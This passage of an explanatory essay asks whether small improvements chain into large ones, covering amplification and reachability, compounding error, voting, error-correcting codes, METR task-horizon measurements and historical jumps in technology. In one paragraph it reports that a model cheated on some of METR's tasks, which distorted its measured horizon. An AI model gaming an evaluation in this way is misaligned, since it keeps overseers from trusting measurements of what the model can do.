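Wiens makes this point about political goals, which may each be achievable with the available resources but not all at once. Silva replies that this is a strange way to judge a single goal, since people deciding whether they can bake a chocolate cake on Sunday don't ask whether they could also make all their other favourite dishes. This is fair for separate goals, but the steps of a journey are more like the ingredients of the cake, because the baker has to be able to afford all of them together.

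The income from one step can also help pay for later ones. If a project starts with a budget of 100, and each of its ten steps costs 20 and then brings in 25, it ends with 150. An AI company that funds its research by selling its products can continue for as long as its income keeps up with its costs. But if the steps bring in nothing and each costs twice as much as the one before, the same budget covers the first two, at 20 and 40, but not the third, at 80.

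### Gains that shrink

Gains of 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, each half the one before, never add up to 16. After each step, the distance left to 16 equals the gain just made, and the next gain covers only half of it. The total after n steps is 16(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which is about 15.98 after ten steps and still below 16 after a million. These gains can still reach a lower endpoint. For example, they reach 12 in two steps.

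If every step adds the same gain, the total eventually passes any finite mark, however small the gain. With gains of 0.01, it passes 1,000 at step 100,001. This is why Chalmers requires each AI to exceed its creator by at least a fixed amount, δ. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, because the total can also pass every mark when the gains shrink. This happens with gains of 8/1, 8/2, 8/3 and so on. The total passes 16 at the fourth step, but growth then slows, and it doesn't pass 80 until step 12,367.

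Both series start with gains of 8 and 4, so an observer who has seen only two steps can't tell whether the total will stay below 16 or grow without limit. The third gains are 2 and about 2.7, which a rough measurement might not distinguish. To predict the total, the observer needs to know why the gains are shrinking.

### Local peaks

Small improvements can also stop because every neighbouring design is worse. Biologists describe this with a fitness landscape, which assigns each genotype (a particular set of genes) a number for how successfully it reproduces. Krug and Oros (2023), in *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes*, call a path through the landscape accessible if fitness rises at every step.

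Suppose an organism has a fitness of 10, either of two mutations alone lowers it to 8, and both together raise it to 15. The organism is on a local peak, so single improvements can't take it any higher, although a better design is only two mutations away. A country where everyone drives on the left would have the same problem if it tried to switch to the right one driver at a time.

*Evolutionary accessibility of mutational pathways* (2011) looked for such valleys in fitness measurements of the mould *Aspergillus niger*, divided into smaller landscapes. Half of these landscapes had no accessible path. The others had four on average, and two had ten.

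Longer routes can be easier to find, because an organism can acquire L mutations in L × (L − 1) × … × 1 different orders. As L increases, the number of orders grows much faster than the chance of any one order working shrinks. Suppose each extra mutation halves that chance. Three mutations have 6 possible orders, each with a 1 in 8 chance of working, which gives an average of 0.75 accessible paths. Ten mutations have 3,628,800 orders, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance, which gives an average of more than 3,500. Individual landscapes can still have none, as half of those from the mould did.

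Whether steps can be chained also depends on the shape of the landscape. Krug and Oros explain that if every genotype's fitness is random and independent of its neighbours', long accessible paths appear only when the endpoint is fitter than the start by more than a certain threshold. But in landscapes based on a trade-off between adapting to opposite environmental extremes, a vast number of accessible paths lead to every local peak. So a sceptic can't show that a peak is out of reach just by showing that the landscape has valleys.

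*Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) shows mathematically that crossing a single fitness valley is enough to make high peaks widely accessible. The organism first drops to its least fit neighbour, and many more paths lead upwards from such a low start. Engineers can do this deliberately if someone will pay for designs that are worse at first. A small-step argument that requires every AI to be better than the last excludes such routes, so it can fail even though the endpoint is reachable.

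### Reachability and obstructions

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined reachability and obstruction in a way that allows for both chains and detours. His definitions apply to policies, which are rules for how a system responds to what it observes. For any policy A, the amplified policy A⁺ is the best policy people can build within a time limit, such as a day, by using A many times along with any other tools they have. For example, A might give the wrong answer when asked whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water, but correctly answer how much of each dissolves in a litre. Someone can then ask A for the two amounts and compare them.

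Let 𝒜 be the class of policies that developers can run efficiently, and let A ⪰ B mean that they are at least as happy with A as with B in any situation likely to arise. Then C is reachable from A if either

- A⁺ ⪰ C, or
- there is a policy B in 𝒜 such that B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B.

A chain of policies leads from A to C, and amplifying each policy gives something at least as good as the next policy in the chain.

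Without the second line, reachability would not be transitive. A⁺ ⪰ C only means that C is within one amplification of A, and two such steps can go further than one amplification does. Reachability would also fail to be transitive if it meant that amplifying A repeatedly eventually gives something at least as good as C. Suppose each policy has a score, and amplification turns a 5 into an 8, leaves an 8 unchanged, and turns a 7 into a 12. Repeated amplification takes 5 to 8 and no further, so 7 would be reachable from 5 but 12 would not, even though 12 would be reachable from 7.

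Christiano's definition solves this by letting developers go from 5 to 7 and then to 12, even though they could have gone from 5 to 8. This is like crossing a valley in a fitness landscape. It may be hard to find the weaker policy that is worth choosing, so an endpoint can be reachable even if no one knows how to get there.

An obstruction is a division of 𝒜 into a lower group 𝓛 and a higher group 𝓗, such that amplifying a policy in 𝓛 never produces a policy as good as even one in 𝓗. C is unreachable from A exactly when some obstruction has A in 𝓛 and C in 𝓗.

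To see why, suppose C is unreachable from A. Let 𝓛 contain A and everything reachable from it, and let 𝓗 contain everything else, including C. If amplifying a policy in 𝓛 gave something as good as a policy in 𝓗, the policy in 𝓗 would be reachable from A and would therefore be in 𝓛. So no such amplification is possible, and there is an obstruction between A and C. Conversely, if there is an obstruction between A and C, any chain from A to C would need a step from 𝓛 to 𝓗. The obstruction rules out such a step, so C is unreachable from A.

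An optimist can prove that an endpoint is reachable by giving one chain of steps that leads to it. By duality, a sceptic can prove that it is unreachable without examining every chain, by finding one division between the start and the endpoint that no single step crosses. For example, a bishop that starts on a dark square can never reach a light one, however long the game lasts, because every move keeps it on the same colour.

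In Christiano's own example, a person's brain stores a random answer, 0 or 1, for every string of 0s and 1s. The only way to learn an answer is to give the person the string, one digit per second. If each round of amplification lasts N seconds, nobody can get the answer for a string of N + 1 digits. The policies that need only the answers for strings of up to N digits form 𝓛, and even a million rounds of amplification can't produce a policy outside 𝓛, because no round is long enough to ask about a longer string. Longer rounds would only raise this limit on string length. Christiano thinks the limit would be harmless if the answers were just random bits, but could cause real trouble if they contained information about how to act effectively.

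### Exact and approximate preservation

The bishop can make any number of moves without leaving the dark squares because each move preserves the colour exactly. A step can be repeated without limit only if it leaves the property wholly unchanged, because even small losses accumulate. Suppose a photocopier loses 0.1% of a picture's detail each time, and someone copies each copy in turn. The 100th copy has about 90% of the original detail, the 1,000th has about 37%, and the 5,000th has less than 1%.

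Digital copying avoids this. The signal for each digit is never perfect, but the machine treats anything close to 1 as 1 and anything close to 0 as 0, so it removes small errors before making the next copy. The copy is exact unless, by chance, an error is large enough to turn a 0 into a 1.

Approximate preservation can still support a chain of limited length. If each step lowers the property by at most ε, and the property can fall by T before it matters, the chain is safe for T/ε steps. With a loss of at most 0.1 points per step and an allowable fall of 5 points, that is 50 steps. The chain can be much longer if the losses shrink. If the first loss is 2 points, the second 1, the third half a point and so on, the total never reaches 4. The same kind of shrinking that can stop an ability from growing to its endpoint can therefore also help preserve a property such as safety.

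The number of generations doesn't matter if each AI gives its successor exactly the goals the first one had, but it does if the goals are only almost the same. Testing a single step may not show which is true, because the change could be as hard to notice as one second's movement of Dummett's clock hand. Comparing each new AI with the first would reveal the drift, but only after it had built up. The case for exact preservation therefore has to come from how the step works, as it does for the bishop and the digital file.

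## What happens when each step only probably works

Suppose that on each stair Maria has a 1% chance of twisting her ankle and having to go home. Every step is still possible, but she probably won't reach the top. Her chance of climbing two stairs is 0.99 × 0.99, and her chance of climbing all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, a task of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts.

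By the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step allows much longer tasks. The chance of finishing falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is. A rise from 99.9% to 99.99% would hardly show up on such a test, but it makes tasks ten times as long achievable.

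In practice, one step's failure often affects the others. There is still a limit on how much harm the failures can do. If step i fails with probability eᵢ, then

P(at least one step fails) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ.

This is the union bound, which is Edgington's rule with steps in place of premises. For 50 steps that each fail 1% of the time, it guarantees at least a 50% chance of finishing, compared with 61% if the failures are independent. For 1,000 such steps, the failure probabilities sum to 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. To guarantee a 90% chance of finishing 1,000 equally reliable steps without knowing how the failures are related, each step must fail no more than 0.01% of the time.

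### Correcting mistakes

All this assumes that nobody catches a mistake. Suppose instead that three people do each step separately and adopt the answer that at least two of them give. If each person is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that two or more are wrong is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298,

or about 0.03%. A task of 1,000 steps now succeeds about 74% of the time. With five people per step, it succeeds about 99% of the time.

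Voting helps much less when people make the same mistakes. Suppose each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a misprint that misleads everyone, and on the other steps each person is wrong 0.9% of the time, independently. Each person's overall error rate is still about 1%, but three voters now get all 1,000 steps right only about 29% of the time. Even a thousand voters per step couldn't raise this above 37%, because they would all get the misprinted steps wrong. Runs of one AI model may also share mistakes, since they come from the same training.

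An easier method is to ask whoever did the step to check it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) warns that asking AI models to reconsider their answers can spoil correct ones. The spoiled answers can easily outnumber the repaired ones, because correct answers are much more common than wrong ones. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, and checking repairs half of its wrong answers but spoils 1% of its correct ones, its error rate rises to about 1.5%.

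### Thresholds

The people or parts that count the votes can also fail. The mathematician John von Neumann tackled this problem in a 1956 paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. One of the parts he considered takes three inputs and outputs whatever the majority of them are, except that with probability ε it outputs the opposite. If each input is wrong with probability η, independently, then the output is wrong with probability

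η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Suppose the parts fail 1% of the time and the inputs are wrong 10% of the time. The error rate is 3.7% after one layer of parts and 1.4% after two, and it then settles at about 1.03%, however many layers follow. If the parts fail 20% of the time, each layer adds more errors than it removes, and the final output is no better than a coin toss. The boundary is at a part failure rate of ε = 1/6.

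A 1.03% error rate is still too high for most purposes, so von Neumann also proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and taking the value that most of the wires carry. If the parts are reliable enough, a larger bundle makes a wrong reading less likely. The machine can run for as many steps as its users want, as long as they can pay for the extra wires and parts.

Quantum computers need this kind of correction even more, because their basic units, called qubits, are easily disturbed. The threshold theorem, proved in 1996, states that arbitrarily large quantum computations can be made as reliable as desired if every component's error rate is below a fixed threshold. *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) explains that above the threshold, the extra qubits needed for encoding add more errors than the code removes. The threshold depends on the machine's design. *Surface code quantum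 error correction incorporating accurate error propagation* (2010) puts it at about 0.75% for the surface code, which arranges qubits in a square grid, but at 0.001% or lower for some other designs in which qubits interact only with their neighbours.

In 2024, Google Quantum AI and collaborators demonstrated a surface code operating below the error threshold, in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*. A code's distance is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the stored information undetected. Each time the team increased the distance by two, the error rate of the stored information fell by a factor of 2.14. Their largest code, with a distance of 7 and 101 qubits, had an error rate of 0.143% per round of correction. *Error Resilience of Fracton Codes and Near Saturation of Code-Capacity Threshold* (2025) cites another experiment below the threshold,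 which used microwaves to suppress one type of error. By January 2026, according to *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Error Correction* (2026), processors had physical error rates of around 0.1%, compared with a threshold of about 1%.

If the factor of 2.14 held for ten more increases, the error rate would fall below one in a million per round. The Google team found one way this small-step argument could fail. When they tested a simpler kind of code up to distance 29, rare events, about one an hour, each caused many errors at once and limited the code's performance. An hour is about 3 billion rounds of correction, so a test of a million rounds would probably have missed these events.

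### How long a task can AI agents complete?

An AI agent is a model with software that lets it act on a computer, for example by running code. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced a measure of how well agents do on long tasks. They paid skilled people to do software tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks at the point where its curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's model o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

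A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The human times come from people new to the project, as a freelancer might be. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and other kinds of work have different horizons.

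METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these figures from METR's data file as of October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (Dec 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
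| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (Apr 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months. The models still did worse than people on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

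The exact horizons are very uncertain. METR (2026) expanded its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that human completion times for long tasks are more often guessed than measured. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

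Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to measure. Metavert reports that METR couldn't give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The full title of METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also mentions that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

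A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may also not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the data to determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily after that, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

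### The half-life model

If an agent can do a day's work half the time, we might expect it to do two days' work a quarter of the time. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this in 2025. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord suggests that an agent has a constant hazard rate, which means that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task, measured in human time, is the same however far it has got. An agent with a 50% horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability

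S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a 50% chance becomes 25%. The model fitted METR's data at the time about as well as METR's own curve did, with one fewer parameter. Ord took this fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that all have to go right, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

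People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would imply. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant rate, they would have had less than a 1% chance of success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because they were better at correcting mistakes. But the group also included people of different abilities, and the more capable ones would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

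The half-life model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For every model in the table above, it is less than a quarter. In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a more flexible curve had changed his mind:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ).

Here λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1, and it falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. The best-fitting k was around 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for people.

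The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate gives a 25% chance of success on a 20-hour task, and k = 0.6 gives 35%. But the longest task the agent can do 99% of the time takes almost nine minutes with a constant failure rate, and about half a minute with k = 0.6. METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the one from the curve Ord now prefers. The data aren't enough to tell which curve is right, so Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

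A falling curve of this kind doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose half the tasks of each length are hard and half are easy, and the agent has a half-life of one hour on the hard ones and ten hours on the easy ones. Its overall success rate is 50% on tasks that take 2.6 hours. With a single half-life of 2.6 hours, it would succeed at 7% of ten-hour tasks, but it actually succeeds at 25%, nearly all of them easy. The hazard rate seems to fall even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that a family of such curves, including METR's, cannot rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task.

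Zhao shows that repeated runs of the same task can help test whether the hazard rate within a task is constant. In the example, an agent that attempts a ten-hour task twice succeeds both times with probability 12.5%, which is also its chance of completing a 20-hour task once. The two probabilities are equal for any mixture of tasks if the hazard rate within each task is constant. If the agent succeeds twice in a row at a task more often than it completes one twice as long, that suggests the rate rises as a task goes on.

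In METR's data, the strongest models were more likely to succeed twice at a task than once at a task twice as long. In the larger suite, succeeding twice at a task was typically about as likely as succeeding once at a task 1.4 times as long. No model's results clearly showed a falling hazard rate, and the results for all five of the strongest models in the older suite pointed to a rising one. These findings depend on several assumptions, and the pattern was no longer clear when Zhao used only the tasks in the larger suite for which METR had measured human times. The results also can't show whether early mistakes cause later ones or whether longer tasks are just harder for AI than the human times suggest.

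METR's repeated runs give another reason to doubt that failures are random slips. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model always fails a task, running it three times and taking a vote won't help.

### When mistakes lead to more mistakes

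To study long tasks without these complications, Sinha and colleagues designed one that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. A model that was 99% accurate on every turn would have had an 86% chance. The models' accuracy fell over the turns, so first-turn results were a poor guide to the whole task.

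Accuracy could have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because the models were imitating their own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated the two by rewriting the record of the conversation. When they made every earlier answer correct, the largest models were still almost perfect on turn 100. The more wrong answers they added to the record, the lower accuracy on turn 100 was, even for larger models.

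"Thinking" models, which are trained to reason at length before they answer, did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes. The Qwen3 versions stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

As in Maria's climb without rests, earlier steps can make a step premise false. The premise may be true of a rested climber but false after 200 stairs, or true of a model that has made no mistakes but false after it has made several. A tester who wants to predict a long run from single steps has to test those steps under the conditions that the run will produce.

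The team also measured how many additions each model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one mistake in 9,750 additions and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,940. Both are more than 99.9% accurate per step, but GPT-5 can do a task five times as long. Sinha and colleagues present their results as observations about the models current in 2025, and further training could change these results.

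### A million steps without a mistake

Later in 2025, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used voting to complete a much longer task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone usually fail when there are more than five or six disks.

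The team used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each vote on each move. Each call received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it had to give the next move and the new position. The system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers are the same, the right answer wins with probability

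1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

The model made a mistake in roughly one answer in 1,000. With a single answer per move, it would have had practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 35% chance of finishing. A lead of three reduces it to about one in a billion and raises that chance to 99.9%. Each extra vote in the lead makes a mistake about a thousand times less likely, so much longer tasks need only slightly larger leads. The team used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

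Shared mistakes were still a problem. If the errors had been independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million moves. Both were wrong much more often when the team accepted very long answers or tried to repair badly formatted ones, so the team discarded such answers as signs of faulty reasoning and asked again. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

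Voting helped much less in the running-total task, where Sinha and colleagues found only marginal gains. One possible reason is that all the votes on a turn were based on the same conversation, including any earlier mistakes, while each call in the Hanoi experiment received only the information it needed for one move. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares the Hanoi system to an error-correcting code, but doesn't extend its analysis to general debates between AIs, where messages can be "soft, persuasive, and sometimes confidently wrong".

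The Hanoi experiment depended heavily on knowing how to divide up the task. The researchers supplied the strategy, every move was the same kind of problem, and a short description of the disks contained everything the next call needed. They could also estimate the error rate in advance by testing a random sample of moves, because they already knew the right answers. Meyerson and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of execution, not insight. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, they had models divide up the problem themselves, and the results were promising. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided this way.

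METR's long tasks are harder to divide. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent's success rate on separate one-hour problems is good evidence about a thousand more of them, but much weaker evidence about a long debugging job. Nobody can list the steps of that job, or test a random sample of them, until someone has found the bugs.

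## What the history of technology shows

Past technologies can show how often progress comes in small steps and what happens when the steps run out. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has collected much of the evidence on this. To learn whether AI was likely to jump ahead of its trend, its researchers looked for jumps in the history of ships, bridges, explosives and other technologies.

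A jump is a problem for any argument that depends on each stage being close to the one before. It doesn't show that the endpoint is out of reach, since people got there anyway.

### How the study measured jumps

AI Impacts (2019) collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have improved in a sudden jump. The suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a prize offer on its website, and Google Images searches for graphs showing abrupt change. The researchers chose technologies to study, picked measures of progress for them, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered historical records.

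AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) expresses the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The increase of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so this is a 95-year jump. If nothing improves for a century and then a century's worth of progress arrives at once, that doesn't count as a jump, because the technology has only caught up with its trend. The researchers called a jump robust if they judged it a clear break from a well-established trend.

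Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 37 trends (38 by another count in the same article). Ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century, and 53 caused smaller or less robust ones. The ten were

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
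- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic superconductor.

About a third of the trends had at least one robust jump of this size, and on average such jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

Jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

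### The Atlantic cable

Until 1858 the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates that the first telegraph cable put the speed of a 140-character message 2,085 years ahead of the previous trend. But the cable took 16½ hours to transmit a 98-word message from Queen Victoria, and it failed after six weeks. Grace estimates that a ship would have been faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

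A permanent cable in 1866 brought a second jump, equal to 1,335 years of progress. It carried six to eight words a minute, compared with a few words an hour in 1858, according to Atlantic Cable's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity*.

The same history looks smooth when measured by the bandwidth-distance product, which is the amount of information a link carries per second multiplied by the distance it covers. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump of more than ten years in this product between 1840 and 2015. A merchant who wanted the price of cotton in London would have cared about the speed of a short message, while a newspaper that wanted whole speeches would have cared more about capacity.

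People had good reason to expect that a telegraph cable across the Atlantic would eventually work. Telegraphs already worked on land, and engineers had laid a submarine cable in 1850. But they didn't know whether they could lay one across an ocean and keep it working, and several attempts failed before one succeeded.

### Nuclear weapons

The relative effectiveness of an explosive is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, the figure for the best explosives rose from around 0.5 to 2. The first nuclear weapons raised it to about 4,500 in 1945. At the earlier rate of quadrupling every thousand years, that increase would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates that the jump was equivalent to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier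 rate. Other reasonable assumptions about the trend still give more than 3,000 years.

The jump was so large because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical reactions. Chemists could have kept improving explosives for centuries without getting close to that much energy.

The cost of an explosion didn't improve in the same way. In 2014 dollars, an early nuclear weapon cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to produce, or $111,000 including development. TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. These figures are rough, and the TNT figure excludes the other parts of a bomb, but they show no sudden gain in explosive power per dollar.

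Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that progress is smoother on measures people care about, because people work hard to find every small improvement. But Grace notes that a nuclear weapon needs only one plane, while the same explosive power in ordinary bombs needs many planes and crews. The cost of destroying a city may therefore have jumped even if the cost of explosive energy didn't.

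Hardly anyone could have predicted the jump to nuclear weapons from the history of explosives. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, physicists came to see such weapons as plausible in about 1939. Before then, there was no working example, and the limits of chemical explosives were no guide to how powerful a nuclear explosive could be. Someone who understood the physics in 1939 could have predicted much more than someone with a chart of every explosive since gunpowder.

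### Jumps with smooth causes

Ships were still the fastest way across the Atlantic in 1918. The next year, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record-holding liners. Aircraft had been improving in small steps since 1903, but none of those improvements shortened the crossing until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles. Then many years of gains in speed shortened it all at once.

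Range and speed were even more closely linked in the first intercontinental missile, in 1957. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start fast to go far. If we ignore air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile launched at speed v at the best angle travels a distance of v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover 2,600 kilometres, it has to leave the ground at about 5 kilometres per second. Its speed over the ground is then about 7,000 knots, compared with 288 knots for the Lockheed Constellation, a record-setting aircraft of 1945.

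Any ballistic missile that could cross the Atlantic was going to break the speed record for the crossing by a huge margin. Grace points out that someone who watched rockets improve faster than planes could have forecast this. The record itself, which combined ships, planes and missiles, showed no sign of the jump beforehand.

### How common jumps are

AI Impacts set out to find jumps, so the share of its trends that contain one doesn't measure how often technologies jump in general. Its researchers treat that share as a loose upper limit on the general rate.

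In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had advanced in a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the jumps were big, which is 24% of the list. Sempere guessed that about a third of those 12, or 8% of the list, would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter rules.

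The list is less biased towards jumps, but the judgements are more subjective. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had studied eight of the same technologies. Sempere thought seven of the eight had plausibly had big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. Both projects suggest that jumps are neither very rare nor the usual way technology advances, but they can't support a precise probability of a jump in AI.

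Another commenter on Sempere's post doubted that the distinction was useful at all, because with enough archival work and hindsight, people can find some measure on which almost anything looks continuous, including the Industrial Revolution. The commenter preferred to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups. For example, progress in shipbuilding may have looked gradual in European dockyards, but its effects would have seemed sudden to the Aztecs.

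In the history of ship sizes, the number and size of the jumps depend on which growth curve the analyst expects. Compared with linear or exponential growth, the tonnage of Royal Navy ships jumped ahead eleven times between 1637 and 1876, by ten to a hundred years each time. A hyperbola, a curve that steepens faster than an exponential, fits the same data with no jumps. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the ordinary trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbola. However, the hyperbola also implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, so it couldn't have stayed accurate for long.

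Sempere answered that a smooth curve on some chart doesn't make a technology continuous. Radar got better over several versions in the Second World War, but Sempere still counted it as a jump because governments paid for so much parallel work that it improved very fast. The better radar made German submarines much less effective.

The objection is strong against anyone who picks the measure after seeing the data, but weaker when people choose it beforehand because a decision depends on it. For example, an admiral who wants to know whether submarines can still hide can ask how far away radar can detect them, and that distance may or may not change suddenly.

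### Chess, where the steps arrived

In computer chess, small improvements did lead to a machine that beat the world champion. Garry Kasparov beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 but lost the rematch 3½–2½ in 1997. AI Impacts tracked the top program each year on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, which didn't include Deep Blue. The top rating rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that the 2008 rating stands out for being four years ahead of the trend.

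A steady rise in a chess program's rating can reverse its results against an opponent quite quickly. Under the Elo system, which most chess organisations use, a player rated 200 points below an opponent can expect to score about 24%, and a player rated 200 points above can expect about 76%. If the opponent's rating stays fixed, a program that gains 50 points a year goes from 24% to 76% in eight years.

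The evidence that a computer could reach champion-level chess by searching through moves came from experiments. Human champions showed only that play at that level was possible. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Labs made versions of his chess machine Belle play each other, and found that looking one half-move further ahead was worth about 200 rating points. Each extra half-move takes about six times as much computation, and computers were getting faster at a rate that could meet that demand. So the case for expecting further improvement rested on a known cause, deeper search, as well as on the trend.

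### Clock speeds, where the steps stalled

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. Intel's desktop processors went from 16 megahertz in 1985 to 1.5 gigahertz in 2000, so their speed doubled about every 2.3 years. They reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest ran at about 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. At the earlier pace, they would have reached about 1,600 gigahertz by then.

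The earlier pace depended on a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. The power a transistor uses when it switches is roughly

P = C V² f,

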